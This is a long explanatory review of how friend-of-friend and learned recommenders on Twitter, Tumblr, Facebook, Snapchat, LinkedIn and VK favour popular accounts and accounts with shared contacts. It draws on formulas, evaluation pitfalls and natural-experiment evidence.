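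*Adamic–Adar*, another common score, may look like a correction for popularity, but it corrects for a different kind. As Li and colleagues define it, each common neighbour counts for less if it has many contacts:

$$AA_{ij} = \sum_{z} \frac{1}{\log |\Gamma_z|}$$

The sum covers the common neighbours $z$, and $|\Gamma_z|$ is the number of contacts each one has. The idea is that a shared link to someone with 20 contacts is more informative than a shared link to someone with 10,000. Adamic–Adar therefore gives less weight to popular intermediaries, but it doesn't directly adjust for popular candidates because the formula leaves out the candidate's own follower count.

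The discount is also mild because it is logarithmic. Suppose the popular account's 40 common neighbours each had 10,000 contacts, while the small account's ten each had only 20. The popular account would still win by 4.3 to 3.3. A two-step walk would reverse the order if the common neighbours followed all of those contacts. It picks one of a neighbour's follows at random, so a path through someone who follows 10,000 accounts has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to any particular one.

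### Drawing paths or drawing accounts

A recommender can pick a random friend of a friend in two ways. It can choose a path at random, as the two-step walk does, which makes an account more likely to be suggested if many paths lead to it. Or it can list all the accounts two steps away and pick one with equal probability, however many paths lead to each. For Ana, the walk favours Eve over Finn by three to one, while picking from the list gives each a 50% chance.

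An even draw still favours popular accounts, because they appear on more users' lists. But an account can appear only once on each list, so its advantage levels off as it gains followers. In the network of 100,000 accounts, 2,500 two-step paths start from each user. At least one of these paths leads to the account with 10,000 followers for about 99% of users, and to the account with 100 followers for about 5%. The larger account is therefore on about 20 times as many lists, although it has 100 times as many followers.

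Data from Twitter show an even larger difference. Su and colleagues estimated how many different people followed an account's followers just before "Who to Follow" launched in July 2010. The number was typically about 10 million for accounts with a million followers and about a million for accounts with 1,000 followers. If users' lists were about equally long, an even draw would suggest the larger account roughly ten times as often as the smaller one. By the theorem, the walk would suggest it about 1,000 times as often.

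The difference would probably be smaller on Facebook. Su and colleagues cite earlier work in which the number of friends of friends rose almost in proportion to the number of friends. They suggest this may be because friendships there are mutual and Facebook limits how many each user can have.

An even draw treats an account that shares one contact with the user the same as an account that shares 30, so it discards much of the information that makes friend-of-friend suggestions useful.

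### What a random network leaves out

Real networks have communities, so follower counts across the whole site can be a poor guide to whom a recommender will suggest. For example, a birdwatching club might have 200 members on a site of 100,000 accounts. One member follows 50 others in the club, and a small account has 50 followers, all of them members. A quarter of the club follows the small account, so the member can expect to share 12 or 13 contacts with it. The member would share only two or three with a celebrity whose 5,000 followers are spread evenly across the site.

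Even a plain count of common neighbours would then rank the club's account far above the celebrity's. Friend-of-friend algorithms favour accounts popular among a user's contacts, who may have little interest in the site's biggest names. This also makes the overlap between recommended accounts and existing contacts larger than it would be in the random network.

The random network also hides how much it matters who follows an account. A new follower with a large audience can bring far more suggestions than an ordinary one. Suppose every user receives one suggestion from a two-step walk, and most users follow 50 accounts. A celebrity with 10,000 followers who follows only 20 accounts would bring each of those 20 about ten suggestions (10,000 × 1/50 × 1/20). An ordinary user with 50 followers who follows 50 accounts would bring each of them 0.02. One follow from the celebrity would therefore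 bring as many suggestions as 500 ordinary follows, so accounts followed by popular people can get a lot of exposure before they become popular themselves.

Large random networks also lack reciprocity. Two accounts in them follow each other only by rare coincidence, whereas people on real sites often follow back. Brzozowski and Romero, in *Who Should I Follow?*, studied how this affects recommendations on WaterCooler, a social network for HP employees. They examined about 282,000 cases in which two people were linked through a third, and found that the first person later followed the second in fewer than 3% of them.

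The rate depended heavily on the direction of the links. It was 10.6% when the shared contact had mutual links with both people, 6.6% when the user followed the contact and the contact followed the candidate, with no links back, and 0.5% when the contact followed both people and neither followed back. The four most promising patterns all included a path of follows from the user to the candidate, which supports the direction of Twitter's walks. But a recommender that treats all such paths alike ignores the extra information in mutual links.

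Brzozowski and Romero found that, for some patterns of connection, more shared contacts made a new link more likely only up to a point. Beyond that point, the rate sometimes fell. The drop may be noise, since few people shared that many contacts, or users may have already noticed these people and decided not to follow them. If the second explanation is right, counting shared contacts would be least reliable for accounts that most of a user's contacts follow, because the user has probably heard of them already.

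People also responded differently once the site made suggestions. Before the experiment, new links were more likely if the shared contact and the candidate followed each other (5.3%) than if only the contact followed the candidate (1.7%). When the site suggested candidates, users accepted more of those with one-way links (15.1%) than those with mutual links (6.0%). One-way follows are typical of popular accounts, so suggestions could make people more willing to follow such accounts. But the experiment didn't measure popularity, and only 227 employees tried the tool, so this is weak evidence at most.

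## Do recommenders that learn from data share the bias?

Many current recommenders learn to rank accounts from past links and responses to suggestions, rather than following a fixed rule such as counting common neighbours. They can learn to favour popular accounts, because those accounts appear in so much of the data, but this isn't inevitable. Researchers have clearly shown the bias in academic tests. Its strength in deployed recommenders is much less certain, because companies mostly report how many extra friendships a new model produces, not who receives them.

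### How a model scores a possible link

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents an account. Suppose a model has given Ana the numbers (2, 1), Eve (3, 1) and Finn (1, 2). A common way to score a possible link is the inner product, which multiplies the numbers in the same position and adds the results. Ana's score with Eve is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, and her score with Finn is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, so the site would suggest Eve first.

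Training gradually adjusts the numbers to raise the scores of linked pairs and lower those of unlinked pairs. Accounts with similar contacts tend to end up with similar numbers, so the model can favour structural overlap even if nobody programs it to count common neighbours.

An account's popularity can affect its scores through the size of its numbers. If Eve's were (6, 2) instead of (3, 1), her score would double with every user. When many different kinds of people follow Eve, making her numbers larger is an easy way to raise her score with all of them at once. Some systems instead use cosine similarity, which ignores size and compares only the proportions between the numbers.

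A *graph neural network* calculates each account's embedding in layers. It starts with a few facts about the account, such as age or activity, written as numbers. The first layer combines these with the same facts about the account's contacts, and the second layer repeats the step, so the embedding also reflects contacts of contacts. The model then scores pairs as before. Unlike a friend-of-friend search, it can give a high score to two accounts that share no contacts.

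### Snapchat's recommender

Snapchat used to find candidates mainly by searching friends of friends. According to *GiGL*, embeddings have since become its largest source of candidates. Snapchat builds a network of recently active users and links any two who have recently interacted. One version of this network had about 900 million users and 16.8 billion links. Snapchat then trains a graph neural network on it to give high scores to pairs who become friends over the following days. For each user, the system searches for accounts with nearby embeddings and passes them to a separate ranking model.

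When Snapchat searched for candidates from the user's own embedding, the results were too alike and missed relevant people. It now searches from the embeddings of the user's friends, which raised two of its business measures by 10.2% and 13.9%. This is close to a friend-of-friend search, but the second step finds accounts that resemble the user's friends rather than accounts linked to them.

LinkedIn's system includes a partial correction for popularity. As Borisyuk, He and colleagues (2024), in *LiGNN*, describe it, the network used for training gives each connection between members $u$ and $v$ the weight

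$$w_{uv} = \frac{C_{uv}}{\sqrt{k_u k_v}}$$

where $C_{uv}$ is their number of shared connections and $k_u$ and $k_v$ are their total numbers of connections. Take a member with 50 connections, who shares 40 of them with someone who has 10,000 and ten with someone who has 100. The weights are 0.057 and 0.141, so the link to the less popular person counts for more. But these weights apply to existing connections in the training data, and the final suggestions could still favour popular members. Adding the embeddings to LinkedIn's search for candidates increased new connections by 2.4%.

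To better describe accounts with little activity, LinkedIn also adds artificial links, only in the training data, from accounts in the bottom 30% by out-degree to about 50 similar accounts in the top 10%. This could help newcomers by giving the model more information about them, or it could make their embeddings too similar to those of very active members. Borisyuk and colleagues report gains for posts and advertisements, but not for people recommendations.

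### Why popularity alone does well in tests

Researchers usually test link predictors by hiding some real links and mixing them with an equal number of random unlinked pairs. The usual measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen hidden link scores higher than a randomly chosen unlinked pair, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect predictor gives 1.

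Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* that this test favours predictors that rely on popularity. An account with 100 links is 100 times as likely as an account with one to turn up in a random sample of links, but the two are about equally likely to turn up in a sample of random pairs. A predictor can therefore do well just by rating pairs that include popular accounts as more likely to be links.

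Suppose a tenth of accounts have 90 mutual links each, the rest have ten, and the links are otherwise random. The popular accounts hold half of all link ends, so each end of a real link belongs to a popular account 50% of the time. For a random pair, the figure is 10%. Now score every pair by multiplying the two accounts' numbers of links:

| Pair | Score | Share of real links | Share of random non-links |
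|---|---|---|---|
| Both popular | 8,100 | 25% | 1% |
| One popular | 900 | 50% | 18% |
| Neither popular | 100 | 25% | 81% |

The score has an AUC of 0.80, although it contains no information about which accounts have anything in common. It would be a poor recommender because it ranks candidates only by popularity, so nearly everyone would see the same accounts.

The advantage grows as links become more unequally distributed. Aiyappa and colleagues derived the AUC for networks whose degrees follow a log-normal distribution, a common approximation for real networks. Their formula simplifies to $\Phi(\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of degree and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUC is 0.84 when $\sigma$ is 1 and 0.98 when $\sigma$ is 2.

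One study compared 26 methods for predicting links on 90 real networks, not all of them social. A score based only on how many links each account has (its degree) had an average AUC of 0.83 and ranked 13th, ahead of half the methods, including some neural networks. The researchers then changed how they chose the unlinked pairs used in the test. They drew pairs at random from a list in which an account with $k$ links appears $k$ times, and kept those with no link. This made popular accounts about as common among the unlinked pairs as among the linked ones, and the degree-only score fell to 0.54 and came last.

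Among the other methods, the graph convolutional network, a standard graph neural network, rose from 14th to second, and node2vec, which learns embeddings from random walks, rose from 17th to fifth. The corrected ranking also agreed better with the results of a test closer to real use, in which each method recommended 50 accounts to every user.

The correction is designed to remove most of the credit a model gets for predicting a preference for popular accounts, even when that preference is real, as it was among Flickr users. So it doesn't show that popularity is irrelevant to people's choices, and is better suited to finding out what else a model has learned.

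A much smaller study, *Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs* (Novák, Rečka and colleagues, October 2026), found an even larger effect. It covered 2,067 links among 383 sites on Tor, a network that hides where sites are hosted. Its degree-only score multiplied the source's out-degree by the target's in-degree. The strictest test paired each real link with a non-link from the same source to a target of similar in-degree.

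| Data | How the non-links were chosen | AUC of the degree-only score |
|---|---|---|
| 90 networks (average) | At random | 0.83 |
| 90 networks (average) | In proportion to degree | 0.54 |
| Tor sites | At random | 0.976 |
| Tor sites | In proportion to degree | 0.665 |
| Tor sites | Same source, target of similar in-degree | 0.550 |

Novák and colleagues tested non-links that were meant to be harder, chosen for their position in the network or the similarity of their text but not matched on degree. The degree-only score did slightly better with these than with random non-links. But two neural network models still reached about 0.90 in the strictest test, so they had learned much more than popularity.

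The Tor network is an extreme case, with links spread less evenly than in friend networks. Directory sites produce almost 95% of the links, and three-quarters of sites link to no other site, so the source site in a randomly chosen unlinked pair usually has no outgoing links.

Aiyappa and colleagues warn that recommenders trained on random non-links could reinforce inequality. In artificial networks with known communities, several graph neural networks identified the communities better when trained on the corrected non-links. This suggests that they had been relying on popularity at the expense of other information. But deployed systems don't necessarily use random non-links. LinkedIn's software can create non-links using the other real pairs in the same batch of training data, where popular accounts are already common. VK uses suggestions that people ignored or hid. The problem with random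 non-links is therefore a good reason to distrust academic rankings of methods, but weaker evidence about what users see.

### Popularity within groups

Even with well-chosen non-links, a model's design can favour popular accounts. Subramonian, Sagun and Sun (2024), in *Networked Inequality*, analysed graph convolutional networks that score pairs by inner product. For two accounts $i$ and $j$ in the same social group, they found that the expected score is approximately

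$$E[s_{ij}] \approx c\,\sqrt{D_i D_j}$$

where $D_i$ and $D_j$ are the accounts' numbers of links within the group and $c$ is a constant for that group. If one candidate has four times as many links within the group as another, its score with the same user is about twice as high.

This happens because these networks compute an account's new numbers as a sum over its contacts, with each contribution divided by the square root of the account's own degree (and of the contact's). An account with 100 similar contacts adds 100 contributions and divides by 10, so its numbers grow about tenfold. With 25 such contacts, the divisor is 5 and the numbers grow about fivefold. Larger numbers then produce larger inner products.

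The result relies on the assumptions that links between groups are rare and that each group is connected closely enough for a short random walk to reach most of it. The neural network must also behave roughly like a linear function, with its internal paths equally likely to be active for every account in a group.

The formal guarantee is weak for two-layer networks, which are common. In a group of 1,000 accounts with about 20 links each, the theorem allows an error more than a thousand times the predicted score. This is a worst case, and real errors may largely cancel out, but most of the support has to come from experiments.

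Subramonian and colleagues ran these models on ten networks of citations, co-authors, LastFM users and Twitch gamers, grouped by attributes such as home country or research field. The formula predicted the models' scores well on most of the networks, and the main exception was one of the Twitch networks. The match looks a little better than it should, because they estimated one constant per group from the same scores the formula was meant to predict. When they replaced the inner product with a small neural network, the correlation between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.83. Popularity still affected the scores, but the formula described its effect less well.

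The formula also fits worse when the model averages over contacts instead of summing as above. In theory, the score then doesn't depend on degree, and in the experiments it was only weakly related to degree. The models described in the company papers are closer to averaging. Snapchat and VK use attention, which takes a weighted average, and LinkedIn uses either attention or a plain average. The theorem therefore doesn't show that their recommenders have this bias. They could still learn it in other ways, and VK's model receives each user's number of friends as an input.

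Many other studies of "degree bias" test whether models are less accurate for accounts with few links. That is a separate problem, because a model can be equally accurate for every account and still favour popular ones. Suppose a model scores a popular account 0.9 for users who would like the suggestion and 0.7 for users who wouldn't, and scores a small account 0.6 and 0.4. It separates the two groups of users perfectly for both accounts. But someone who would like only the small account still sees the popular one first, because 0.7 is higher than 0.6.

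### Learning from suggestions that an earlier model chose

A recommender can learn from people's responses only for the accounts it has shown them. VK trained its model on 1.4 billion suggestions from three years of records. A suggestion counted as a success if the user added the person as a friend, and as a failure if the user ignored or hid it. Utushkin and colleagues point out that the model therefore predicts whether people accept suggestions, not which friendships would form without them.

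Learning from an earlier recommender's records can favour popular accounts, depending on how the model uses those records. Suppose the earlier recommender showed a popular account to 1,000 people and a small one to ten, and that one in ten people would accept either. The popular account would gain about 100 acceptances and the small one about one. A model that learned from total acceptances would rank the popular account much higher. A model that learned from acceptance rates would rate the two equally on average, but its estimate for the small account would be very unreliable. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten people would accept, which would give the small account an estimated acceptance rate of zero. An account that the earlier recommender never showed would have no record.

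VK's results show how hard such records are to interpret. Ranking the suggested people by their number of friends gave an average AUC of 0.505 for predicting which ones a user would add, barely better than guessing. The new model reached 0.628. Popularity may hardly affect whom people add on VK, or the earlier system may have hidden its effect. That system had already chosen these candidates, partly by their shared contacts, so a person with few friends may have appeared only because other evidence was strong. The result also doesn't show how popular the suggested people were compared with everyone else.

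Snapchat trains its recommender on new friendships instead of responses to suggestions. These friendships should include some that the recommender never proposed. This probably reduces the problem without removing it, because earlier suggestions produced some of the friendships.

LinkedIn faces the same problem with a feature, described in *PAIR* (Shangguan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), that recommends profiles for Premium members to view. For each profile a user clicked, the training data include three that they didn't, preferably ones they had seen in the same session. If there are too few, LinkedIn adds random Premium members. The random profiles broaden the comparison, but the model always treats them as failures, even though the user never had the chance to click on them.

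### Language models that choose people

The LinkedIn feature uses a language model to turn the text of each profile into an embedding, and combines it with the profiles the user has recently clicked. It is designed to find people who are useful to the user, not just similar. An engineer looking for a job, for example, may want to see recruiters more than other engineers. This could reduce the bias towards people with shared contacts. The profile text covers jobs, education and skills, not the number of connections, so popularity would mainly affect the recommendations through past clicks. Clicks rose by 7.5% in a live test, but that doesn't show whether clicks became more or less concentrated on a few people.

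Most research on how language models choose links uses simulations instead. In *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), four models, including GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, built networks of 2,000 nodes. They almost always chose the node with the most links. This is a much stronger preference for popularity than Flickr users showed, but the models knew only how many links each node had.

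*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) criticises this kind of set-up because people rarely meet others as just a name and a number of links. In a redesigned simulation, the models talked to one another and couldn't see these numbers, yet some still gained far more links than others. Inequality can therefore appear without showing the numbers, but it doesn't prove that the models chose each other for their popularity.

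Popularity seems to matter less when models have more information. In *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (2024), language models chose links in real networks, including Facebook friendships at American colleges. Similarity influenced their choices most, while popularity and shared contacts usually had smaller positive effects. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) also found preferential attachment when language models formed their own networks. According to the paper, this can be efficient if the most capable models become central, but harmful if it shuts out other capable models.

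Studies of language models that recommend items such as films or products report mixed results on popularity bias. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) found that the models still had this bias, while the survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that it is often weaker than in traditional recommenders. These findings are compatible, because the models can favour popular items less than traditional recommenders do and still be biased towards them.

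These findings are probably weak evidence about the friend suggestions people see today. The models in the simulations chose from the information in a prompt, whereas Snapchat, LinkedIn and VK search among hundreds of millions of accounts with models trained on their own users' behaviour. Several of the language models tested are also old. The results would be more relevant to a site that asked a general-purpose language model to pick people from a short list, especially if the list included follower counts.

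## How did recommended links differ from spontaneous ones on Tumblr?

Recommended links on Tumblr went to much more popular blogs than spontaneous links, and to blogs that shared more contacts with the user. Aiello and Barbieri compared the two using links from 2015. The differences are large, but the algorithm may not be their only cause. Users chose which suggestions to accept, some relied on suggestions more than others, and the method for identifying recommended links can also misclassify them.

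### How the researchers told the two kinds apart

Tumblr kept one log of the suggestions that appeared on each user's screen and another of the blogs each user followed. Aiello and Barbieri combined the two for links created after January 2015. They counted a link as recommended if the user followed the blog shortly after it appeared among the suggestions. They counted all other links as spontaneous, whether the user had found the blog through a search, a friend or a reposted message. The paper doesn't specify how long "shortly" is.

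Tumblr has not published the algorithm behind its suggestions, which drew on the topics users chose and on friends of friends. The panel showed four blogs, reshuffled from a larger pool when the page reloaded, and users could click "explore" to see more. Reshuffling gave blogs outside the top four some chance of being seen and probably spread attention more widely than a fixed list would have.

About 73% of recommended links on Tumblr connected users to friends of friends. Aiello and Barbieri attribute the other 27% to suggestions based only on topics. The Tumblr results therefore combine two kinds of suggestion, and might have looked different for either kind alone. On Twitter, nearly all recommendations were for friends of friends, according to Su and colleagues.

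### Popularity and shared contacts

Aiello and Barbieri sampled 200,000 links, half recommended and half spontaneous. The median in-degree of the followed blogs was about ten times higher for recommended links than for spontaneous ones, and the median Jaccard similarity was four times higher.

A blog with ten times the usual number of followers isn't necessarily famous. Aiello and Barbieri report only the ratio between the two medians, so the typical recommended blog could have had hundreds of followers or many thousands. Follower counts on Tumblr varied widely. In a June 2014 sample of 77 million accounts, about half had no followers, while the most popular had 5.22 million (Shin, Cetintas and colleagues, 2015, *Tumblr Blog Recommendation with Boosted Inductive Matrix Completion*).

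The large number of blogs without followers also helps explain the gap. A friend-of-friend search can't find a blog that nobody follows, because no path leads to it, but a person can still find one, for example by looking up a friend who has just joined.

Some of the overlap also arises because every link from a friend-of-friend search begins with at least one shared contact, while a spontaneous link may begin with none.

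But that minimum of one shared contact can't explain the whole difference. The recommended median was four times the spontaneous one, so the spontaneous median must have been above zero, which means at least half of the spontaneous links in the sample also had a shared contact. Recommended links must therefore usually have had more overlap than the search guarantees.

Popularity probably doesn't explain all of the difference in similarity either. Suppose a user follows 50 blogs and spontaneously follows another that has 100 followers, one of whom is among her contacts. The Jaccard similarity is 1/149, or 0.007. Now suppose she is recommended a blog with 1,000 followers. If the number of shared contacts rose in proportion to popularity, as it would in a random network, she would share ten contacts with it, and the similarity would be only 1.4 times higher. For it to be four times higher, she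 would need to share about 27. Two medians aren't enough to establish what happened with any particular link, but one would expect this pattern if recommended blogs were especially popular among the user's own contacts.

Aiello and Barbieri also compared contacts that users added when their ego-networks were the same size. Recommended contacts were still more popular and had more common neighbours. Their Jaccard similarity also rose steadily as ego-networks grew, whereas for contacts in general it rose only between 100 and 1,000 members. Tumblr's growing reliance on friends of friends could explain the steady rise.

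Zhang and colleagues get the popularity result backwards when they summarise Aiello and Barbieri's study. They contrast it with Su and colleagues' study of Twitter, but Aiello and Barbieri say their finding supports the Twitter result. Zhang and colleagues also say the comparison covered Flickr and Tumblr, although Aiello and Barbieri had no recommendation records for Flickr. The finding about diversity comes from a separate experiment that matched users who had the same early contacts.

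### More compact networks and more frequent follows

Recommended contacts also tended to be closer to the blogs a user already followed. In ego-networks of the same size, adding a recommended contact raised the average distance between members 5% less than adding a spontaneous one. The effect is small. If a spontaneous contact raised the average distance by 0.020 links, a recommended one would raise it by 0.019.

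Spontaneous contacts were far more likely than recommended ones to start a separate piece of the user's ego-network, with no links to the user's other contacts. A friend of a friend can't do this, because at least one of the user's contacts already follows them. Only the 27% of recommended links that closed no triangle could have started a new piece, and some of those probably didn't, because the recommended blog followed one of the user's contacts.

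Ego-networks with at least one recommended contact were also more compact than those Aiello and Barbieri classed as fully spontaneous. The average distance was 2% smaller in networks with fewer than 50 members and 10% smaller in networks with 200 or more. Recommended contacts alone seem unlikely to have produced the 10% gap. Even if every contact had been recommended, and each had increased the distance by 5% less, the finished network would have been at most about 5% more compact, and many of these networks presumably contained mostly spontaneous contacts.

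Each recommended contact may have had a greater effect in large networks, or users may have found further nearby blogs through the ones Tumblr suggested. But people who already followed a close-knit set of blogs may have been more likely to accept suggestions. The researchers could identify recommended links only from 2015. Unless they excluded older links, some of the "fully spontaneous" networks probably contained links that Tumblr had recommended earlier.

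Tumblr users followed an average of 2.67 blogs per batch, but batches with at least one recommended link averaged 2.35, or 12% fewer. The median wait between batches was 12 days overall and five days between consecutive batches that both included a recommended link. Recommendations may therefore encourage people to follow fewer blogs at a time but more often.

Aiello and Barbieri explicitly avoid this causal conclusion, because active users may see and accept more suggestions. Account age could also matter. Batches became smaller and closer together in time as ego-networks grew, so recommended batches would show the same pattern if they came mostly from established users. The researchers could also identify recommended batches for only about ten months, so they couldn't observe a longer wait between two of them, while their other Tumblr data covered about eight years.

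### What could explain the differences?

The simplest explanation is that Tumblr mostly showed users popular blogs with many shared contacts. Aiello and Barbieri write that the recommender picks such blogs "by design", which is likely given how friend-of-friend searches work. But they report only suggestions that users accepted, so their results don't show how popular the suggested blogs were overall.

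Users may have added to the bias by accepting some suggestions more readily than others. If the panel showed popular and small blogs 100 times each, and users accepted 12 suggestions of popular blogs and four of small ones, three-quarters of the recommended links would go to popular blogs despite equal exposure. A difference of this size is realistic, since Su and colleagues found in Twitter data from October 2015 that users accepted suggestions of the most popular accounts at more than three times the average rate.

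In *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024) removed users' choices by having some automated accounts accept every suggestion on Twitter. In autumn 2022, they created 20 accounts, each of which began by following one candidate for the US Senate. Ten logged in twice a day and followed every account in the "Who to Follow" panel except paid promotions. The other ten ignored the panel and followed accounts that their contacts had retweeted. The accounts that accepted every suggestion ended up in dense networks where people often followed each other back. Twitter's suggestions alone could therefore lead a user to closely connected accounts. This effect might have been weaker on Tumblr, because its suggestions were based on topics.

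The people who used Tumblr's panel may also have differed from those who didn't. For example, newcomers tend to follow popular accounts, so if they also relied more on suggestions, recommended links would go to more popular blogs even if the panel had no influence. The comparison between ego-networks of equal size largely rules out this explanation, but it doesn't rule out others, such as that people who click on suggestions prefer mainstream blogs. A better test would compare recommended and spontaneous links made by the same users at about the same time.

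The time-window rule could make the difference in popularity look too large or too small. Suppose a popular blog appears in a user's panel on ten days a month and a small blog on one. If the user finds both blogs independently, the popular one is much more likely to have been in the panel shortly before, so the rule is more likely to count that follow as recommended. This error exaggerates the difference. But if a user notices a suggestion and follows the blog a week later, the rule counts the link as spontaneous, which makes the two groups look more alike.

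Mistakes of the first kind could be common. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) studied more than 4,000 Amazon products that had sudden shocks in their data, to estimate how much activity recommendations cause that would not have happened without them. According to Microsoft's *Data Mining for Causal Inference*, a summary of a talk about the work, at least 75% of clicks on Amazon's recommendations would probably have happened anyway. The figure may be very different for Tumblr, where a user might never come across an obscure blog without a suggestion. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that the recommender caused every follow that came after a suggestion.

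Spotify has a similar problem with music recommendations. In *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, Vlontzos (2026) explains that Spotify credits a recommendation only with streams that follow within a short time. It also withholds recommendations from some users and counts what they stream on their own over several days. Vlontzos used both sets of data to train a model that recommends something only if the user is likely to stream it with the recommendation and unlikely to without it. In a test on millions of users, the model showed 7% fewer recommendations, with no statistically significant fall in how much recommended content people consumed. Aiello and Barbieri had no comparable group of Tumblr users who were randomly chosen to receive no suggestions, so they couldn't estimate how many recommended links would have formed anyway.

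### What happened when the recommenders launched

By 2015 Tumblr's recommender had been running for more than two years and had probably influenced spontaneous links too. Its launch in October 2012 also allows a comparison of the same network before and after. Aiello and Barbieri attribute the sharp rise in triangle-closing links between 2012 and 2013 to the launch.

The timing fits, but this is weak evidence by itself, because the number of links that close triangles rises whenever a site grows, and users who follow more blogs close more triangles by chance. The number of triangles each new link closed would be more informative, and researchers have measured this on Facebook.

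In *Link and Triadic Closure Delay*, Zignani, Gaito and colleagues (2014) studied about 60,000 Facebook users in the New Orleans network between September 2006 and January 2009. Before Facebook introduced "People You May Know" on 26 March 2008, each new friendship closed an average of about one and a half to two triangles. The average then quickly rose to between three and four, and stayed there.

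In the week of the launch, 60% of new friendships were between people who had both been on Facebook for more than six months, and 20% were between people who had both been on it for more than a year. Many of these people probably knew each other already but hadn't got round to linking, or hadn't realised that the other was on Facebook. The share of such delayed friendships returned to its earlier level after the summer. The recommender seems to have cleared a backlog of these friendships at first, but its effect on triangles lasted longer.

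Malik and Pfeffer, in *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data*, used the same records to estimate the size of the jump. They fitted separate curves to the data before and after the launch and measured the gap between them on the launch date. The number of triangles closed by each new friendship rose from about 6.0 to 9.9, an increase of 64%. The number of new friendships per day, which had averaged 314 before the launch, rose by between 201 and 356, depending on how the researchers fitted the curves.

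The two studies probably disagree about the number of triangles because they treated undated friendships differently. Zignani and colleagues left them out, while Malik and Pfeffer assumed they had existed from the start, which gave each new friendship more triangles to close. Both found a large, abrupt increase, which matters more here than the exact numbers. Attributing the increase to the recommender requires assuming that earlier trends would otherwise have continued, but the sudden change on the launch date makes this fairly convincing. The records are incomplete because they come from profiles that outsiders could see, which covered only about 52% of the New Orleans network.

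### How far the results apply to Facebook and LinkedIn

The Facebook launch suggests that the finding about shared contacts also applies outside interest networks like Tumblr. Any site that searches friends of friends will tend to recommend people who share contacts with the user.

The tenfold difference in popularity is much less likely to carry over to Facebook and LinkedIn. Millions of people could follow a Tumblr blog without its owner doing anything, whereas a connection on Facebook or LinkedIn requires the other person's agreement. Facebook also limits how many friends each user can have. People looking for someone they know may also care less about popularity. On VK, another network of mutual friendships, Utushkin and colleagues found that a suggested person's number of friends was almost useless for predicting whether a user would add them.

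*Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) reports experiments that used the choices of 19,923 American users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X to measure how much they valued their connections. Closer ties were worth more on Facebook and Instagram, while weaker ties were worth more on LinkedIn and X. People with weak ties to each other often share few contacts, so a recommender that favours shared contacts could miss more of the connections that users value on LinkedIn than on Facebook.

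## Did Twitter's recommender make popular accounts more popular?

After Twitter launched "Who to Follow" in 2010, popular accounts received a larger share of new follows. But their follower counts still grew by a smaller percentage than those of moderately popular accounts, so the launch did not make the biggest accounts pull ever further ahead. Most of the evidence comes from Su and colleagues, who compared Twitter's network in the weeks before and after the launch.

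### Who gained followers after the launch

Twitter rolled the recommender out to all users over about a week, starting on 30 July 2010. Su and colleagues treat the launch as a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange but can analyse much like an experiment. Its exact timing had little to do with other events, and Twitter released no other major product around then. New links rose from 7.7 million a day to 9.5 million, and the rise remained statistically significant when the researchers allowed for user growth and the day of the week.

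Research on shopping led to two opposing predictions about which accounts would receive the extra links. Chris Anderson argued in *The Long Tail* that recommendations mainly help people discover obscure products. Daniel Fleder and Kartik Hosanagar argued that recommendations can make bestsellers sell even more, because a system that learns from past sales has little data on products that few people have bought. A third possibility was that all accounts would gain by the same percentage.

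Su and colleagues took accounts that were at least 30 days old at the launch and grouped them by how many followers they had 30 days before it. They then compared how many new followers each group gained in the four weeks before the launch and the four weeks after. Accounts with 100,000 followers or more gained followers about 50% faster after the launch, while the groups with between one and 10,000 followers gained them only about 15% faster.

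The share of new links going to accounts with at most 10,000 followers fell from 75% in the two weeks before the rollout to 71% in the two weeks after. These shares cover all new links, most of which people would presumably have made anyway. Applying them to the daily totals gives a rough estimate of where the extra links went. Accounts with more than 10,000 followers went from about 1.93 million new links a day to 2.76 million, so they received about 46% of the extra links, compared with 25% of new links before the rollout.

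The share of new links that were reciprocal also fell, from 38% before the launch to 36% afterwards. Su and colleagues counted a link as reciprocal if both accounts had followed each other by August 2015, which gave people five years to follow back. If the recommender left ordinary links unchanged, only about a quarter of the links it added became reciprocal. This fits the shift towards popular accounts, whose owners are less likely to know their followers.

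The share of new links that closed at least one triangle rose from 72% to 75%. Even if every extra link had closed a triangle, the share would have reached only about 77%. The median number of triangles per link rose more, from five to seven. Facebook's friendship records show a similar jump after the site introduced "People You May Know".

### Why proportional suggestions helped the biggest accounts most

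Su and colleagues' theorem about two-step walks and Twitter's suggestions from October 2015 both indicate that Twitter suggested accounts roughly in proportion to their follower counts. If users accepted all suggestions equally often, every account should have gained roughly the same percentage of its existing followers. Disproportionate exposure therefore doesn't seem to explain why the biggest accounts got a boost three times as large.

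The answer lies in how fast accounts were growing already. Before the launch, accounts with more than a million followers grew by about 0.1% a day, while those with between 100 and 1,000 followers grew by about 0.3%. Adding the same percentage to both makes a bigger difference to the slower one. Su and colleagues use an extra 0.05% a day as an illustration, which would work out as follows:

| | Account with 1,000 followers | Account with 1 million followers |
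|---|---|---|
| New followers a day without the recommender | 3 (0.3%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Extra followers a day from the recommender | 0.5 (0.05%) | 500 (0.05%) |
| Increase in daily gains | 17% | 50% |
| Growth rate with the recommender | 0.35% | 0.15% |

The increases of 17% and 50% are close to those on Twitter. In the last row, the larger account still grows at less than half the rate of the smaller one. "Rich get richer" therefore describes a change from the earlier pattern, in which popular accounts grew even more slowly.

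Su and colleagues prove the general rule in a short lemma. Suppose an account with $x$ followers gains $g(x)$ new ones a day by itself, and the recommender adds $cx$, a fixed percentage of its followers. The recommender then multiplies the account's daily gains by

$$z(x) = \frac{g(x) + cx}{g(x)} = 1 + \frac{c}{g(x)/x}$$

The term $g(x)/x$ is the account's growth rate without the recommender. If it falls as accounts get larger, then $z(x)$ must rise, so larger accounts get a bigger relative boost.

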